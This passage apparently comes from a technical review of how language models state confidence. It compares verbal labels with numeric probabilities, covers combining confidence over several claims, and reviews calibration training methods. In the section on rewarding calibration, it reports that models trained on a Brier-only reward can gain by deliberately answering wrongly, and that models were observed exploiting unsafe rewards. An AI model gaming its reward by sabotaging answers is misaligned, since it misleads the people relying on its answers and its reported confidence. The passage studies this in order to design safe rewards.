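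It is much harder for a new confidence format to add information about which answers are right. In *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B to state its confidence either as a whole number from 0 to 10 or in words such as "Doubtful" and "Likely". The model answered using a document retrieved by search. For the version trained on numbers, adding the document raised accuracy but also increased expected calibration error (ECE), because confidence rose more than accuracy.

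Jang and colleagues got better results by training a separate predictor on records of which documents had led to right decisions. It used the query and the document to estimate whether a user would reach the right decision, and it beat both stated formats on accuracy, AUROC, ECE and the Brier score. Its gains came partly from choosing better documents, but its calibration was still better without that step.

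None of these comparisons scores the simplest graded scale, five labels each with a printed range, against numbers for the same answers. Tao and colleagues used the five levels in their hedging dataset to generate sentences, and the models under test never chose among them. Smolin and Wilder used five options with printed ranges, but to test consistency rather than accuracy. Results for numbers can't replace results for labels either, since numbers and labels barely agreed in the small models Ghosh and colleagues tested.

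A good test would keep each answer fixed, ask for a label in one prompt and a number in another, and then sort the numbers into five ranges, one for each label. If the AUROC were 0.72 for the original numbers and 0.68 for both the sorted numbers and the labels, the labels would have lost only what rounding loses, and a program could produce them from the numbers. If the labels reached 0.75 instead, asking for words would have drawn out information that no rounding of the numbers could reproduce.

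## Confidence in answers made of several claims

Most tests of stated confidence use questions with one short answer. But a market report or repair plan contains dozens of claims, and its reader often needs to know how likely it is that all the important ones are right.

The probability that every claim in an answer is correct can be far lower than the accuracy of the separate claims. In *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025), a model with 11 billion parameters worked through conversations that averaged 13.5 linked questions. It answered 81.2% of the questions correctly but completed only 16.1% of the conversations without a mistake. If errors were independent, it would complete a conversation of average length without a mistake about 6% of the time. The actual rate is higher partly because short conversations are easier to finish without a mistake, and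 probably also because errors occur together, since a wrong answer early in a conversation can lead to more wrong answers later.

### Reasoning with "probably"

If Ana will probably come to dinner and Ben will probably come too, it doesn't follow that both will probably come, because the doubts add up, as they do in Kyburg's lottery paradox. Kyburg called inferring the combined claim from the separate ones "conjunctivitis". But if both will probably come, it does follow that Ana probably will.

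*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 13 such steps, using 14,320 yes-or-no questions. The table gives the average accuracy on five of these steps. Guessing would score 50%.

| Step | Valid? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably A" to "might A" | yes | 74.3% |
| "Probably A and B" to "probably A" | yes | 69.5% |
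| "Probably A" to "certainly A" | no | 68.3% |
| "Might A" to "probably A" | no | 44.7% |
| "Probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B" | no | 42.8% |

On average, the models did worst on the step that matters most for long answers, but they differed greatly from one another. The next table shows how often some of them correctly rejected the step when the question contained no negation. One version of the question is about two people who might each go to the same party, and the other is about one person who might attend an event and might give a presentation.

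| Model | Two people, one activity | One person, two activities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 56% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 6% |
| Average of all 29 | 52% | 39% |

The second version is an imperfect test because someone who presents at an event also attends it, so a person who will probably present will probably do both. The step is still formally invalid, but "yes" is a sensible reply to that question, so Sonnet's 56% is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it looks.

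A model can also reject the invalid step just because it tends to say no. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the valid reverse step in 23% of cases when the question was about the first person named, and in 66% when it was about the second. To detect this tendency, Hasan and colleagues calculate a "competence floor", the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is right and its accuracy on questions where "no" is right. A model that always says yes gets 0, and a coin toss gets 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best reached 0.675.

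The wording of the question greatly affected these scores. Average accuracy was 67.7% for "Does it follow that…?" and 29.2% for "Does it not follow that…?". In another comparison, writing "not correct" or "not valid" instead of "incorrect" or "invalid" lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 33.6%. In ordinary English, "Does it not follow that…?" invites agreement, so a model's "yes" may mean that the conclusion does follow. The benchmark counts that answer as wrong when the step is valid.

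Leaving out negated questions raises the number of models above the floor only from 9 to 10, so negation can't explain why most models fail. It does explain the strongest models' modest scores, since without negated questions the floor is 0.98 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7.

Hasan and colleagues also switched off reasoning wherever a model allowed it, used the lowest reasoning setting for the two GPT-oss models, and took the first word of each reply as the answer. The results are therefore a reason not to let a model combine hedges with little or no reasoning, but they don't show how well it can combine them with more.

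### The conjunction fallacy and numeric probabilities

The conjunction fallacy is the judgement that two things are more probable together than one of them is alone. This is impossible, because whenever both are true, each one is true. For example, someone might give a probability of 0.6 that Ana will come, 0.6 that Ben will come and 0.55 that both will. These numbers may be too optimistic, but they can all be right if Ana and Ben usually go out together. If the probability for both were 0.65 instead, the three numbers could not all be right.

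Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, picks from a fixed list of options and gives each a probability, so that other software can act on the result directly. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on a famous problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly all 500 times, but on an altered version with the same logic, it chose wrongly all 500 times. It gave the impossible option a probability of about 97%, so a program that accepted only confident answers would have accepted all of these errors.

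Jev may simply have known the answer to the famous version. In 15,000 further responses to 30 conjunction problems, it broke the rule 54% of the time, about as often as someone guessing between two statements would. Its accuracy also varied greatly with the wording and the order of the options.

Forecasting questions provide a test in which models have no famous answers to remember. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of future events and checked whether the numbers were consistent. An event and its opposite should add up to 1, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same number. The third check, on nested events, is another form of the conjunction rule. If Russia controls at least 75% of the Donbass, it also controls at least 70%, so the first claim can't be more probable than the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave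 80% to the first and 60% to the second.

The same model put the chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by a certain date at 35%, and the chance of neither happening by then at 88%. At those prices, someone who bought a bet paying $1 on each outcome would spend $1.23 and collect $1 whatever happened.

When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the cases for nearly every combination of model and check. When they asked related questions in the same chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in three of the 30 cases and Gemma 4 31B in one.

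The failure rate for separate chats somewhat overstates the models' inconsistency. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a failure, and the models' output was partly random, so a difference of one point between two runs was enough. Some of their paired descriptions also differ in meaning, since a court can temporarily block a rule without striking it down. Neither point explains the answers of 60% and 80% for the Donbass.

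The improvement within one chat occurs because the model's earlier numbers are in its context, so it can fit new ones to them. This makes the set consistent but not necessarily accurate, since a bad first number can shift the others towards it. Still, anyone who wants to combine a model's confidence in several claims should ask about them all in one chat.

Other researchers have found numeric ratings to be coherent. According to Hasan and colleagues, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 to rate conjunctions, "A or B" statements, and events with their opposites. They concluded that GPT-5 appears to have a consistent internal model of probability. They also found that its ratings fit quantum-probability models, which psychologists use partly because they permit some violations of the ordinary rules of probability. GPT-5 may therefore have rated some conjunctions above one of their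 parts, even though its ratings were judged coherent.

This finding is compatible with the results of Hasan and colleagues, although they consider it contrary to their own. Their 29 models did not include GPT-5, and they asked for a yes or no in many wordings, while Imannezhad and colleagues asked for numbers with one fixed prompt. A model could easily give sensible numbers in response to one prompt and inconsistent yes-or-no answers when the wording varies.

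Reasoning also greatly improves probability arithmetic. In another test by Filbry and colleagues, models had to work out which of several fictional proteins best explained a measurement. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave the two leading candidates 64% and 36%. With reasoning, it gave the correct values, 97% and 3%.

On a harder problem with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a simulation it could not run, then gave 85% to a candidate whose true probability was 26%. Once it could run Python code, it gave 27%. If a model has already stated its confidence in each claim, letting a program do the multiplication is safer.

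### How good is confidence in a single claim?

A program can't get a reliable overall confidence by multiplying unreliable confidences in individual claims. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had DeepSeek Flash write five short claims about each of 20 people and give a confidence for each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and didn't settle the other 12. Mean confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones. The difference is in the right direction, but five contradicted claims are too few to measure it well.

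Most of DeepSeek Flash's apparent errors came from problems with the answer key. Another model judged the claims and marked 20 as contradicted, but Meyer and colleagues checked those by hand and overturned 15. Without that check, DeepSeek Flash would have seemed to make four times as many errors.

When DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 gave their confidence in fixed answers to trivia questions, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed that confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. A change of this size hardly matters for one claim but can matter a great deal when a program multiplies the confidence values for several claims.

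Some answers depend on facts and reasoning that the reader doesn't see. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five older models yes-or-no questions that required reasoning. They asked separately how sure each model was of its answer, of the facts it had used and of its reasoning. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points. Their confidence in the facts and reasoning tended to rise with their confidence in the answer, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.92.

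Confidence in a yes-or-no answer made of several claims can be higher than the product of the confidence in each part, because the answer can be right by luck. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to its facts and 0.9 to its reasoning, and the two are independent. The probability that both are sound is 0.81. If a flaw in either leaves the answer with an even chance of being right, the answer is right with probability 0.81 + 0.19 ÷ 2, or 0.905. By its own figures, the model would be overconfident if it stated 0.95 for the answer, but not if it stated 0.88.

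Asking about the parts can also help find answers that contain an error. Mavi and colleagues compared scoring a whole conversation once with scoring every step and using the lowest score to decide whether to flag the conversation. Scoring the steps raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.62 for the model's stated confidence, and from 0.69 to 0.95 for a separate scorer they trained on marked answers.

The method was less reliable on school mathematics. The AUROC of stated confidence stayed near 0.55 with or without step-by-step scoring, and when GPT-4.1-mini judged the solutions, step-by-step scoring lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.67. Perhaps a capable judge needs the result of a calculation to detect an error in one of its steps.

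### Multiplying, or taking the weakest claim

Researchers have tested two of the combination rules directly in AI systems. One multiplies the claims' confidences, and the other, the minimum rule, takes the lowest.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both rules to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The model wrote its solution as a series of claims and stated its confidence in each. Nobody graded the individual claims during training. Instead, a program combined the confidences into one number for the whole solution, and the model earned more reward the better that number matched whether the final answer was right.

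Suppose the model writes ten steps that lead to a wrong answer and gives each of them 80%. The product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong answer, so the model loses little reward even if several of the steps are false. Under the minimum rule, it can reach 11% only by giving 11% to at least one step. This encourages the model to identify the step most likely to be wrong.

The results on 100 very hard competition problems fit this account. The table gives a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE), and GPT-5 graded the separate claims for correctness.

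| Model | ECE, whole answer | AUROC, whole answer | ECE, single claims | AUROC, single claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Trained with the product | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Trained with the minimum | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.79 |

The product and minimum rules both improved the model by far more than they differed from each other. The product was better calibrated for whole answers, and the minimum for single claims. With so few problems, the gaps could easily change in another test, but there is a convincing reason for them. Errors in a solution tend to occur together, so the product gives the right confidence for the whole answer only if the confidences in the separate claims are too high. The minimum is more useful to a reader who wants to know which step to check.

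King and colleagues multiply ratings of smaller claims, without any training, to judge whether an AI agent has finished its task. One model splits the claim "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims and attaches evidence from the record of the agent's actions. The model then rates each smaller claim in a separate request, and a program multiplies the ratings.

In one case, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance. The claims that it had created the case, set the right status, linked a survey and notified the employee each got a probability between 0.93 and 0.96. The combined probability for the claims about the main task was 0.71, which fell to 0.58 when the program included further claims about data integrity and company policy. The chance that something had gone wrong was therefore over 40%, even though no single claim looked doubtful.

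The next table compares this method with asking the same model, Qwen-3.8 27B, how likely it was that the agent had succeeded. The last column shows the Brier score from assigning every run the overall success rate for its set of tasks.

| Tasks | Success rate | ECE, one question | ECE, product | Brier, one question | Brier, product | Brier, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 73% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
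| Office workflows | 39% | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Long tasks with supplied skills | 49% | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The product was much better calibrated, but its Brier scores were about the same as those from giving the success rate as the confidence every time. It was also no better overall at telling successes from failures. Its AUROC was 0.57, 0.62 and 0.65 on the three sets, against 0.66, 0.60 and 0.65 for the single question. The method mostly lowered the model's inflated confidence to about the right level, which is still useful to someone who has no record of past runs from which to calculate a success rate.

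The multiplication itself produced the gain. On a separate set of 495 runs, King and colleagues showed the model the full list of claims and evidence and then asked for one overall number, which gave an ECE of 0.35. When a program instead multiplied the confidences in the separate claims, ECE fell to 0.10. The product was also better calibrated than the other rules they tried that need no training data, including averages and the minimum.

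This success partly depends on two errors cancelling out. Models are usually overconfident about each claim, which makes the product too high, and claims tend to fail together, which makes it too low. The errors may not be the same size. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Qwen, the average product on the office workflows was 0.15, but the agents succeeded 39% of the time.

A single bad rating can also make the overall result wrong under either rule. In one run, an agent entered a forbidden status, got an error message and corrected the mistake. The list of evidence included the error but not the correction, so the claim about company policy got 0.10 and the whole run 0.08, although the agent had succeeded. A person can still use the list to find the step behind the 0.08 and overrule the rating.

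### One answer, with numbers and with labels

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether they can take their car and their dog to an island on Saturday morning. The assistant says yes based on five claims, all of which must be true for the trip to work. The confidences are invented, and the labels come from a five-label scale on which "very likely" covers 0.8 to 1 and stands for 0.9.

| Claim | Number | Label |
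|---|---|---|
| The ferry sails on Saturdays | 0.99 | very likely |
| The first sailing is at 9:10 | 0.97 | very likely |
| Dogs may travel on it | 0.95 | very likely |
| The road to the harbour is open | 0.90 | very likely |
| The ferry still has room for a car | 0.82 | very likely |

The next table shows what a program can calculate from each column.

| Result | From the numbers | From the labels |
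|---|---|---|
| Probability that all five are true, if independent | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Lowest and highest probability, however the claims depend on each other | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| Expected number of false claims | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Claim to check first | room for a car | five-way tie |
| Probability for the trip if that claim proves true | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The labels give a reasonable estimate of the overall probability only because the five numbers happen to average close to 0.9. The trip would work with probability 0.95 if every claim had a confidence of 0.99, and with probability 0.37 if every claim had a confidence of 0.82, but the labels would give 0.59 in both cases.

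The range for the labels is also too narrow, because the program treats every "very likely" as exactly 0.9. If it allows any value from 0.8 to 1, the probability for the trip lies between 0.33 and 1 if the claims are assumed independent, and between 0 and 1 without that assumption.

The numbers also help the traveller decide what to check first, which matters more to them. Calling the ferry company about space for the car is the most useful check, and confirmation would raise the chance of a successful trip from 0.67 to 0.82. The labels give the traveller no reason to do this before checking the sailing time.

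If the words have no assigned numeric meaning, a program can only apply the minimum rule and report that the trip is at most "very likely", which the traveller could already see.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are informative. A model that writes 0.95 after every claim gives the program a product of 0.77 for any five-claim answer and no indication of which claims to check. Overconfidence also grows with the number of claims. If claims rated 0.95 are true only 85% of the time, the model is off by 0.10 on one claim, but five independent claims are all true with probability 0.44, so the product is off by 0.33. A program that had found "very likely" claims to be true 85% of the time could calculate 0.44 from the labels, which is more accurate than the 0.77 calculated from the model's numbers.

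## Correcting labels with data and training models to use them

Setting a label's probability from data requires grading a sample of past claims and finding the share under that label that were true. If 85% of the "very likely" claims were true, a program can from then on use 0.85 for that label instead of an assumed 0.9. This method needs no access to the model and works with any set of labels.

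### How many graded claims a label needs

The share is only an estimate. If a label's claims are true with probability p and the sample contains n of them, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 500 graded claims and five equally used labels, each label gets 100 claims. If a label's claims are true 90% of the time, the margin of error is about 6 points. With 100 equally used numeric values, each value gets only five claims, and the margin at the same 90% rate is about 26 points. Five claims can't produce a share of exactly 90%, and 59% of the time all five will be true, so the table will give that value a probability of 1.

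Using fewer labels reduces sampling error but increases rounding error. The next table shows the combined effect of both errors on the Brier score, assuming 500 graded claims, labels used equally often, and accurate credences spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Labels | Claims per label | Margin at 90% | Added by rounding | Added by sampling error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | ±4 points | 0.0208 | 0.0008 | 0.0216 |
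| 5 | 100 | ±6 points | 0.0033 | 0.0017 | 0.0050 |
| 8 | about 63 | ±7 points | 0.0013 | 0.0027 | 0.0040 |
| 20 | 25 | ±12 points | 0.0002 | 0.0067 | 0.0069 |
| 100 | 5 | ±26 points | 0.0000 | 0.0333 | 0.0333 |

With K labels and N graded claims, the total added error is roughly 1/(12K²) + K/(6N), which is smallest when K is the cube root of N. That gives about 8 labels for 500 graded claims, 5 for 125 and 20 for 8,000. With 500 graded claims, estimating a separate correction for each of a hundred values would add more error than the 0.0225 added by leaving every number uncorrected when each is 15 points off.

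This is a real advantage of coarse labels, but a program can get it from numeric probabilities too, by sorting them into five or eight bins before it counts. It can also use narrower bins later, once there are more graded claims. Models rarely use all labels equally often, so some labels may have few claims to count. If 300 of the 500 claims are "very likely" and only 10 are "unlikely", the measured share of "unlikely" claims that are true has a margin of error of about 28 points if the actual share is 30%. With numeric probabilities, the program can set the bin boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of claims.

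Numbers also allow a correction that uses all 500 claims at once. Platt scaling fits a curve with two adjustable parameters, a and w:

corrected odds = a × (stated odds)^w

Suppose the fit gives a = 1 and w = 0.5. A stated probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which the curve converts to 3 to 1, or 0.75. A stated 0.99 becomes 0.91, so both numbers fall but remain different.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared Platt scaling, which fits a curve, with bins in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, using scores for how confident five models' answers sounded. A version of ECE fell from 0.280 to 0.109 with Platt scaling and to 0.110 with bins. The choice hardly matters when there are enough graded answers, but a curve is better when there are few. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports Li and Yang's finding that 50 graded examples are enough to restore most of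 the calibration lost when the questions change, because the change affects a model's ranking of its answers less than its confidence levels. Splitting 50 claims among five labels would leave ten for each, which gives a margin of error of 19 percentage points for a label whose claims are right 90% of the time.

### When the questions or the model change

A label's observed accuracy depends on the questions in the sample. In Yeh and colleagues' data, the models' wording sounded about equally confident on exam questions, reading comprehension and questions that invite misconceptions, with average confidence from 0.78 to 0.84. Accuracy on the three sets was 72%, 56% and 49%. A correction learned on the exam questions therefore cut the wording's calibration error on the misconception questions by only 12%, compared with 40% for a correction learned on the misconception questions. Corrections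 transferred well between the reading comprehension and misconception questions, where overconfidence was similar.

Those transfers all helped at least a little because the models were overconfident on every set. A correction can do harm if a model is overconfident on the old questions but not on the new ones. Suppose "very likely" starts at 0.9, but those claims are true 70% of the time on hard questions, so the table sets the label to 0.70. If they are true 95% of the time on easier questions, using 0.70 there adds 0.0625 to their expected Brier score, while 0.9 would have added 0.0025.

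In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one correction learned on one kind of mathematics question gave worse calibration than raw token probabilities when applied to another kind. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports the same result for some image classifiers when the images were severely altered.

A new model also needs a new table, because the same stated confidence can correspond to different accuracy in different models, as Dai and Wang's results showed. Detecting such changes takes more grading. If the share of "very likely" claims that are true falls from 90% to 80%, grading 100 claims before the change and 100 after is barely enough to distinguish the fall from chance.

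A check on new questions should include the Brier score, since a table can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of corrections for models that judge answers, ranks the Brier score above ECE for that reason.

### Carrying the correction back into words

A corrected table helps a program, but someone who reads "very likely" still sees the old words. Yeh and colleagues' method rewrites the answer so that its wording matches the corrected confidence. It works in four steps:

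1. Three small language models each rate three times how confident the answer sounds. The ratings give an average and a measure of how much they agree.
2. Platt scaling, fitted on graded answers, corrects the average and leaves the agreement unchanged.
3. A program looks up the corrected confidence in a list of hedging phrases with known ratings and picks the five closest.
4. Another model rewrites the answer with those phrases as a guide, keeping its content.

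The method can also start from a different signal, such as token probability or agreement among 20 sampled answers. The next table gives the results when Yeh and colleagues fitted the correction on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest. AUROC is computed from the wording itself, before and after the rewrite.

| Dataset | Cut in ECE, from wording | Cut in ECE, from agreement | AUROC, original | AUROC, from wording | AUROC, from agreement |
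|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 38% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Reading comprehension | 43% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Misconceptions | 40% | 45% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

When the method started from the answer's own wording, it greatly reduced calibration error but left AUROC almost unchanged. This is expected because Platt scaling applies the same increasing function to every score, which preserves their order, and AUROC depends only on that order. AUROC improved only when the method replaced the original hedges with a better source of confidence.

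The same three models rated the phrases in the list and judged the rewritten answers, so the results show only that these models read the new wording as intended. Human readers disagree much more about hedges, so the improvement for them could be smaller.

### Which label a scoring rule rewards

Training can do more than a table because it changes which label a model chooses for each claim. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were the first to train a language model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic answers. The target confidence for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, given either as a percentage or as one of five words, each covering a fifth of the scale.

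Words and numbers worked about equally well, and labels with meaningless names worked slightly better than labels with names such as "lowest". The model was trained on addition and subtraction. On questions with several right answers, its Brier score was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for always giving the constant confidence that scored best in training. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant. The targets were also crude. The answer 10 × 10 = 100 could get a low label because GPT-3 was bad at most two-digit multiplications.

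A scoring rule avoids the need for such targets. Suppose each label stands for a fixed probability, m, and the model's credence in a claim is p. As with rounding, choosing a label adds (m − p)² to the expected Brier score, so the best label is the one whose m is nearest to p. The model should switch from one label to the next halfway between their values, which is 0.8 if "likely" stands for 0.7 and "very likely" for 0.9.

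The values assigned to the labels therefore set the boundaries between them, regardless of the labels' wording. A designer can set a boundary at 0.99 by scoring the top two labels as 0.98 and 1. Other proper scores put the boundaries elsewhere. Under the logarithmic score, for example, the boundary between labels scored as 0.7 and 0.9 is about 0.81.

Under this rule, training on coarse labels also can't teach a model to express differences in confidence within a single label's range. If five labels cover equal ranges of probability, the model scores best by answering "very likely" whether its credence is 0.82 or 0.98.

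### ConfTuner's loss, step by step

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) built this rule into a training method called *ConfTuner*. It needs only answers graded right or wrong.

1. The model answers a question and begins a line for its confidence.
2. At that point, a program reads the token probability of every value on the scale and rescales these so that they add up to 1. Call the result for the i-th value qᵢ.
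3. The program grades the answer, with y = 1 if it is right and y = 0 if it is wrong.
4. It computes the loss, Σ qᵢ(y − mᵢ)², which is the average Brier score over everything the model might have written.
5. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss.

Suppose the scale has five labels, and the model would write "very likely" (0.9) with probability 0.6, "likely" (0.7) with probability 0.3 and the middle label (0.5) with probability 0.1. The loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.658 if the answer is wrong and 0.058 if it is right. If half of such answers are right, the average loss is 0.358. Always choosing the middle label would give a loss of 0.25, so training moves probability towards that label. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is smallest when all the probability is on the value nearest the true chance of being right.

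They used scales of 0 to 100 and 0 to 9. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on 2,000 questions took four minutes, lowered average ECE over five datasets from 0.277 to 0.108, and raised AUROC from 0.592 to 0.674. AUROC also rose for the other two models they trained, so training, unlike a correction table, improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones.

Training depends on the choice of questions as much as a table does. The version of Llama trained on questions about Wikipedia articles had an ECE of 0.041 on new questions of that kind, while a version trained on school mathematics had an ECE of 0.231 on the same questions.

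### Rewarding calibration

Reinforcement learning lets a model try out answers and makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. If the reward is the Brier score alone, a model can do better by deliberately answering wrongly. A model with a 40% chance of solving a problem loses 0.24 on average if it tries and states a confidence of 0.4, but loses nothing if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0.

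Adding one point for a right answer solves this, since an honest attempt then earns 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16. But if the Brier penalty counts double, the attempt earns −0.08 and the deliberate mistake scores higher again. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that combining this reward with the penalty is safe only if the penalty's weight is at most 1. They also observed models exploiting unsafe rewards on ordinary datasets.

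Even a safe reward may improve calibration without improving discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with three such methods. During training, calibration error (ECE) fell from about 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, but discrimination (AUROC) also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

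They blame the small range of values the model tried. Before training, fewer than 5% of its reports were below 0.5, and in eight attempts at a question it used about five different values at most. The pull towards a value is

probability of writing the value × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose the right confidence for an answer is 0.3, but the model writes 0.95 in 99% of attempts and 0.3 in the other 1%. Training then pushes the model towards 0.3 about 25 times more weakly than if it wrote each value half the time. It is easier for training to lower the model's usual value from 0.95 to 0.8, which improves average calibration but doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

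The fall in AUROC is less alarming than it looks, because Wang and colleagues measured it on the training run. On separate mathematics tests, RLCR, the best-known of the methods, raised average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. The training set included only questions that the model got right some of the time, but not always, which may have made discrimination look worse during training.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is the average of the question's success rate and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the attempts succeed, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The training set has the same number of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from both right and wrong answers, but it learns reasoning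 only from the right ones.

With this preparation, RLCR's ECE on the mathematics tests fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. The three most common confidence values made up 21% of its reports, down from 68%.

The improvement doesn't prove that the narrow range caused the problem, since CalibSFT also taught the model directly which answers were wrong. One of Wang and colleagues' tests suggests that range matters less than they think. When they skipped the balancing, three values made up 92% of the fine-tuned model's reports, yet its AUROC before reinforcement learning was slightly higher than the balanced model's (0.82 against 0.80).

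### A graded scale that became a yes or no

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) is a preregistered attempt to train a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, to state confidence that matches its own consistency. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of correct answers to a question set the target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

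The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target confidence of 95%. The model learned to write 95% regardless of the question. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57% to 50%, and the study failed under its preregistered rules.

In an exploratory test, Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. But the model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%, about equally often. Answers given 5% were right 22% of the time, and answers given 95% were right 77% of the time. Accuracy was again about 50%.

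The two values come from the training targets, because the model had got 85% of the training questions either right every time or wrong every time. A table of observed accuracies would correct 5% to 22% and 95% to 77%, each with a margin of about 4 points. The resulting two-label scale would be well calibrated and would separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's original percentages did.

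### Are coarse targets easier to learn?

If a few labels are easier to learn than many numbers, models trained on labels should separate right answers from wrong ones at least as well as models trained on numbers. Wang and colleagues trained models with RLCR using four confidence formats. The table gives their results with CalibSFT, on mathematics and on general questions unlike those in training.

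| Format | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 0.159 | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.677 |
| 0 to 9 | 0.141 | 0.841 | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| Steps of 0.05 | 0.121 | 0.861 | 0.193 | 0.712 |
| Steps of 0.01 | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Steps of 0.05 separated right from wrong answers as well as steps of 0.01 did, but their ECE on mathematics was 0.035 higher. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 moves a number by at most 0.025, so rounding alone can't explain the increase. Using three labels gave the lowest AUROC on both kinds of question. ConfTuner found a smaller difference in the same direction, with Llama reaching an AUROC of 0.725 when trained on a scale of 0 to 9 and 0.738 on a scale of 0 to 100.

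Without CalibSFT, three labels seemed to succeed in one case, the general questions, where their ECE was 0.241, compared with 0.328 for the default format with steps of 0.01. But Wang and colleagues scored "high" as 0.75, so models using labels couldn't express more confidence than that. The models got about 44% of these questions right. A model that always said "high" would therefore have an ECE of 0.31, and one that always wrote 0.95 would have an ECE of 0.51, although neither model's confidence would help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The three labels also had a lower AUROC than the default format, 0.642 against 0.687, so the coarse scale did hide poor discrimination in this case.

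There is no sign that coarse targets are easier to learn. Some of the loss with three labels must come from ties, which rounding the finer reports to three labels would also produce. Wang and colleagues don't separate this from the effect of training on coarser targets. Five labels might do better than three. Lin and colleagues found that five labels did about as well as numbers, but they tested GPT-3 on simple arithmetic. For now, the safer choice is to train a model to report probabilities in steps of 0.05 and use a program to convert them into five labels for readers who want words.
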